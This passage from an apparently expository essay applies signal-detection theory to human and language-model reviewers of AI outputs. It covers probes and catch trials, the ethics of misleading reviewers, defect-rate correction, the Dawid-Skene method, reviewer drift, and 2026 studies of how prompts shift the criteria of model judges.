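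The benefit was greatest for targets that resembled the probes. In the second experiment, 160 people looked for a T and an O at the same time. When every probe contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people inspected about as many shapes overall but looked first at those similar to the more common probe, which may explain the difference. Similarly, a reviewer who keeps seeing probes with false references may learn to check references first and still overlook a missing contract clause.

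In the fourth experiment, unmarked probes helped even without feedback, but only with the more common of two targets. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making certain targets seem more common. They suspect that sensitivity improved, because false alarms didn't increase, but false alarms were too rare to calculate d′. The hit rate in the fourth experiment rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If people had only become more willing to report a target, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen to about 1.5%, and the experiment might well have missed that change. The eye movements are better evidence that people searched more effectively.

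Probes can also give a reviewer a good reason to be stricter. Adding 50 defective probes to 250 outputs with 25 defects raises the share of defective items from 10% to 25%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 falls from 1.10 to 0.55. H then rises from 46% to 67%, and F from 2% to 6%. For the real outputs alone, this criterion is too strict unless a mistaken approval is about three times as bad as a mistaken rejection.

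Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe earlier work that mixed bursts of frequent targets into searches for rare ones. In a simulated luggage check, 2% of 1,000 X-ray images contained a target. People also saw ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets, and got feedback on them. They no longer missed rare targets at a higher rate than common ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the same. Later studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that bursts also raised d′. The effect fades within a few dozen images, so the bursts have to continue. In the luggage experiment, they added 40% more images.

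Airports already use probes routinely. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results are too low must take extra training. Becker and colleagues cite research which found that detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the airports may have differed in other ways. American performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how well the system works.

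### Catch trials in breast screening

Chen and Howe tested whether catch trials, extra images that always contain a target and come with feedback, could replace a second reader in breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The experiment imitated this system with students, who searched for a target that appeared in 4% of images. In the alternative system, only one student read each image first, and the time saved went to catch trials, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Two other students then checked anything the first had marked, and a target counted as found if either agreed.

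In the first experiment, the target was a faint letter T. Catch trials made people more willing to report a target, and there was weak evidence that d′ was higher than with double reading. The second experiment used blurred discs that imitated tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. The hit rate probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no higher. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

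The rule for combining verdicts can't easily explain the extra false alarms. If everyone had judged independently and in the same way under both systems, the catch-trial system would have confirmed fewer targets and fewer false alarms, because it had only one first reader. But the experiment had only 14 first readers, none of them radiologists. It also compared catch trials against using a second reader, so it doesn't show that catch trials are useless when there is only one reviewer. For AI outputs, catch trials look most promising when defects are obvious once noticed, such as a leaked phone number. When the output is a debatable argument, they may just make reviewers reject more.

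### The ethics of misleading reviewers

Altered feedback also makes people stricter. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. One group repeatedly read that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, both invented figures. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms. Its c was lower, and its d′ did not differ significantly. Falsely telling a third group that they were doing well had no detectable effect. In another experiment, people who read false figures about both kinds of error raised more false alarms than a group without feedback but didn't reliably miss fewer cancers.

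The case for such deception is that a missed cancer harms a patient, while a misleading message does the reader little harm. But a developer can try to produce the same shift honestly by explaining how bad each error is. Deception also has drawbacks. People who heard they were doing badly rated their effort at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 without feedback and 4.5 among those who heard they were doing well. Reviewers who discover the lie have reason to distrust accurate feedback too. A paid annotator may worry about losing work over errors they never made.

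Hiding which items are probes is easier to defend than lying about the results. Reviewers can agree to work that contains tests without knowing where the tests are, as airport screeners do. Chen and Howe told their participants about the catch trials because they thought a hospital couldn't deceive professional radiologists. Testing reviewers without telling them is harder to justify, especially if the results affect their pay. Users of an AI product also need protection from the probes, because a faulty edit planted in their project could do damage if they approved it.

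Measures that don't deceive reviewers, such as asking them to pledge to do their best, may also help. In a letter search by Kunar and colleagues, people who signed such a pledge missed fewer targets and had a higher d′. The pledge made no detectable difference when people searched mammograms.

### Estimating how many defects get through

Suppose probes show that a reviewer rejects 60% of defective outputs and 2% of good ones, and that the same reviewer rejects 6% of ordinary outputs. If p is the share of ordinary outputs that are defective, then

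0.06 = 0.60p + 0.02(1 − p), so p = (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) ≈ 6.9%.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For 1,000 outputs, it gives the following numbers.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 41 | 28 | 69 |
| Good | 19 | 912 | 931 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

About 2.9% of the approved outputs are defective, and nearly a third of the rejected ones are good. The 6% rejection rate looks like a fair estimate of the defect rate only because the 28 missed defects and 19 mistaken rejections almost cancel out.

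The estimate is only as accurate as the measured values of H and F. With 40 defective probes, the standard error of H is √(0.60 × 0.40/40), or about 0.08, so H could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The share of approved outputs that are defective would be 5.4% if H were 45% and 1.5% if H were 75%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many probes.

Small errors in F matter even more for the estimated defect rate. An error of one percentage point in F changes p by about 1.6 points, while the same error in H changes it by only about 0.12 points. With 100 good probes, F has a standard error of 1.4 points, which adds more than 2 points of uncertainty to an estimate of 6.9%. The developer would need about 600 good probes for F to add no more uncertainty than H does with 40 defective probes.

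Probes that are too easy make the reviewer seem more accurate than they are. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the defective probes but only 60% of real defects. The formula then gives a defect rate of 4.5% and puts the share of approved outputs that are defective at 0.5%, when the true share is 2.9%. Recognizable probes have the same effect, because annotators may take special care when they notice a planted error's odd format or a question that keeps coming back. If the good probes are unusually clean, the estimate of F is too low and the estimated defect rate is too high.

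The best probes, or test items with known answers, are real outputs that experts have checked thoroughly. They should include some that ordinary reviewers approved by mistake, because a set of defects that reviewers have already caught leaves out the ones they tend to miss. Developers can also ask a few annotators to guess which items are probes. If the annotators guess better than chance, the probes are too recognizable and need revision.

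### Estimating error rates without known answers

When there are no test items with known answers but several reviewers approve or reject each output, the Dawid-Skene method can estimate the reviewers' error rates from their pattern of agreement. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979.

1. Make a first guess at the probability that each output is defective, such as the share of its reviewers who rejected it.
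2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of a defect. A reviewer's H is the share of the defective fractions that they rejected, and F is the share of the good fractions that they rejected. The average probability is the prevalence.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each output's probability. Start with the odds p/(1 − p). Multiply by H/F for each reviewer who rejected the output and by (1 − H)/(1 − F) for each who approved it.
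4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that the estimated prevalence is 10% and that there are three reviewers. Reviewer 1 has an H of 84% and an F of 16%, and the lenient reviewer 2 has 50% and 2.3%. A third, who is close to guessing, has 55% and 45%. If only reviewer 2 rejects an output, the odds that it is defective are

(0.10/0.90) × (0.16/0.84) × (0.50/0.023) × (0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.38,

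a probability of 27%. If the other two reject an output and reviewer 2 approves it, the probability is again about 27%. A majority vote would approve the first output and reject the second, although the evidence against them is almost the same.

The method needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers' verdicts can combine in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies, too few to estimate the five unknowns (two values of H, two of F and the prevalence). Three reviewers give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. The developer also has to assume that most reviewers are better than chance, because swapping "good" and "defective" throughout would fit the data equally well.

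The method fails when reviewers share errors, because it assumes that their mistakes are independent given whether an output is good or defective. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are defective, and every reviewer rejects the 50 obvious ones but approves the 50 that are smoothly written. If they also approve all the good outputs, the method estimates that 5% of outputs are defective and that every reviewer is perfect. Actually, 10% are defective and reviewers catch only half of them, so H is 50%. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

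Probes can expose a shared blind spot if they include the kind of defect that reviewers miss. In step 3, the developer fixes each probe's probability at 0 or 1, so if all reviewers approve a known defect, the estimated H falls for each of them. The basic method still gives each reviewer one H and one F for all outputs, whereas CleanRM estimates them separately for each output.

### Has the reviewer changed, or have the outputs?

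Suppose reviewer 1 rejects 30% of outputs in January and 20% in March. The AI system may have improved, reducing the share of defective outputs from 20% to 6%. Or the share may still be 20% and the reviewer may have become more lenient, with c rising from 0 to 0.45. Probes can distinguish these explanations. On equally difficult probes, H and F stay at 84% and 16% if the outputs have improved, but fall to about 71% and 7% if the reviewer has become more lenient. With about 80 defective and 110 good probes a month, each drop would be twice its standard error.

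Hidden repeats of earlier outputs don't require a known answer, and because the output is the same, a change in quality can't explain a changed verdict. Drift would show up as an imbalance between changes to approval and changes to rejection. If 27 of 100 verdicts change, 13 in one direction and 14 in the other is no sign of drift, but a split of 20 to 7 would be hard to explain by chance.

| What has changed | New outputs | Repeated outputs | Probes of constant difficulty |
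|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer outputs are defective | fewer rejections | no trend | H and F unchanged |
| Reviewer is more lenient | fewer rejections | more changes to approval | H and F both lower |
| Reviewer is less able to spot defects | depends on the mix | more changes in both directions | H and F closer together |

The repeated outputs must be a random sample of all earlier outputs. If a developer repeats only rejected outputs, every changed verdict will be a change to approval, and a reviewer whose standards haven't changed will seem to have become more lenient.

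If training removes the obvious defects and leaves subtle ones, a reviewer may do as well as ever on probes written in January while missing most of the defects in March's outputs. The developer therefore needs some old probes to check whether the reviewer has changed and some new ones to measure H on current outputs.

### Using a language model as the judge

Developers already use language models as judges in training and evaluation. A model doesn't get tired, and a developer can have it judge each output in a separate session so that earlier outputs can't influence it. But several studies from 2026 show that these judges also have criteria, which prompts can easily shift.

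Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge whether answers to questions about images were correct. They then repeated the test with a plausible explanation added to each answer.

| | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Correct answers rejected (F) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% | 58.3% |
| Answer with a plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 56–57% |

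When answers came with an explanation, the judges' criterion moved toward approval by an average of 0.39, with no clear change in average d′. Accuracy barely fell because the judges also accepted more correct answers, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the shift. The explanations' content seems to matter, since generic filler text slightly increased rejections. Deliberately persuasive arguments raised approval no more than plain ones. Two of the 14 models, however, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included.

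Equally accurate models can also make opposite mistakes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models on checking answers to difficult questions against a reference answer, and their average accuracy was 96.5%. Mistaken approvals made up 81% of the errors with a short prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, three models made only mistaken rejections, while another made only mistaken approvals. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on it, so the study, like the Dawid-Skene method, can't detect an error that nearly all the models share.

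A developer may want a judge's criterion to change with its instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that replacing a strict safety rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70% of four models' verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". But rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can also affect verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges with differently worded versions of the same instruction, and repeated the identical prompt to measure and subtract their ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

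Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured how telling a model the prevalence affects its judgments. Six models, each in an early version and a fully trained one, judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. When the prompt put the share of AI texts at 80% instead of 20%, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. An ideal judge would change its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The early versions changed theirs by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six fully trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. Telling a judge that defects are rare could therefore make it far more lenient than the information justifies.

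In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that instructions to be strict or lenient barely moved the criterion of two small models, and that the strict instruction lowered their sensitivity. Comparing a third model with its instruction-trained version suggested that this training had mainly changed the criterion. But the study measured the probability the models assigned to their own answers, so it is only indirect evidence about models that judge someone else's work.

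Model judges are much easier to measure than people. A developer can run one on 4,000 defective probes instead of 40, which cuts the standard error of H from 0.08 to 0.008. But establishing whether the probes resemble real defects is just as hard, and the developer has to repeat the measurement whenever the prompt or the model changes.

### When the reviewer can't tell the difference

The correction from H and F estimates how many approved outputs are defective, but it can't identify them. Like CleanRM's corrected loss, it also becomes unreliable when H and F are nearly equal. A stricter criterion doesn't make up for a reviewer's poor ability to tell good outputs from defective ones. When 10% of outputs are defective, reviewer 1's approvals contain about 2% defects, and reviewer 1 rejects 16% of good outputs. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 would have to reject about 99.8% of good outputs to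 reach the same 2%.

Some models in Laubrock's study had no useful sensitivity to adjust. One fully trained model had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, meaning it tended to rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the same articles almost perfectly, so the text did contain enough information to tell them apart. Reversing the model's verdicts would have helped with these articles but not with textbook summaries, where its d′ was about zero. Giving the models new information, in the form of 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt, raised d′ reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages, although some models still did worse than chance.
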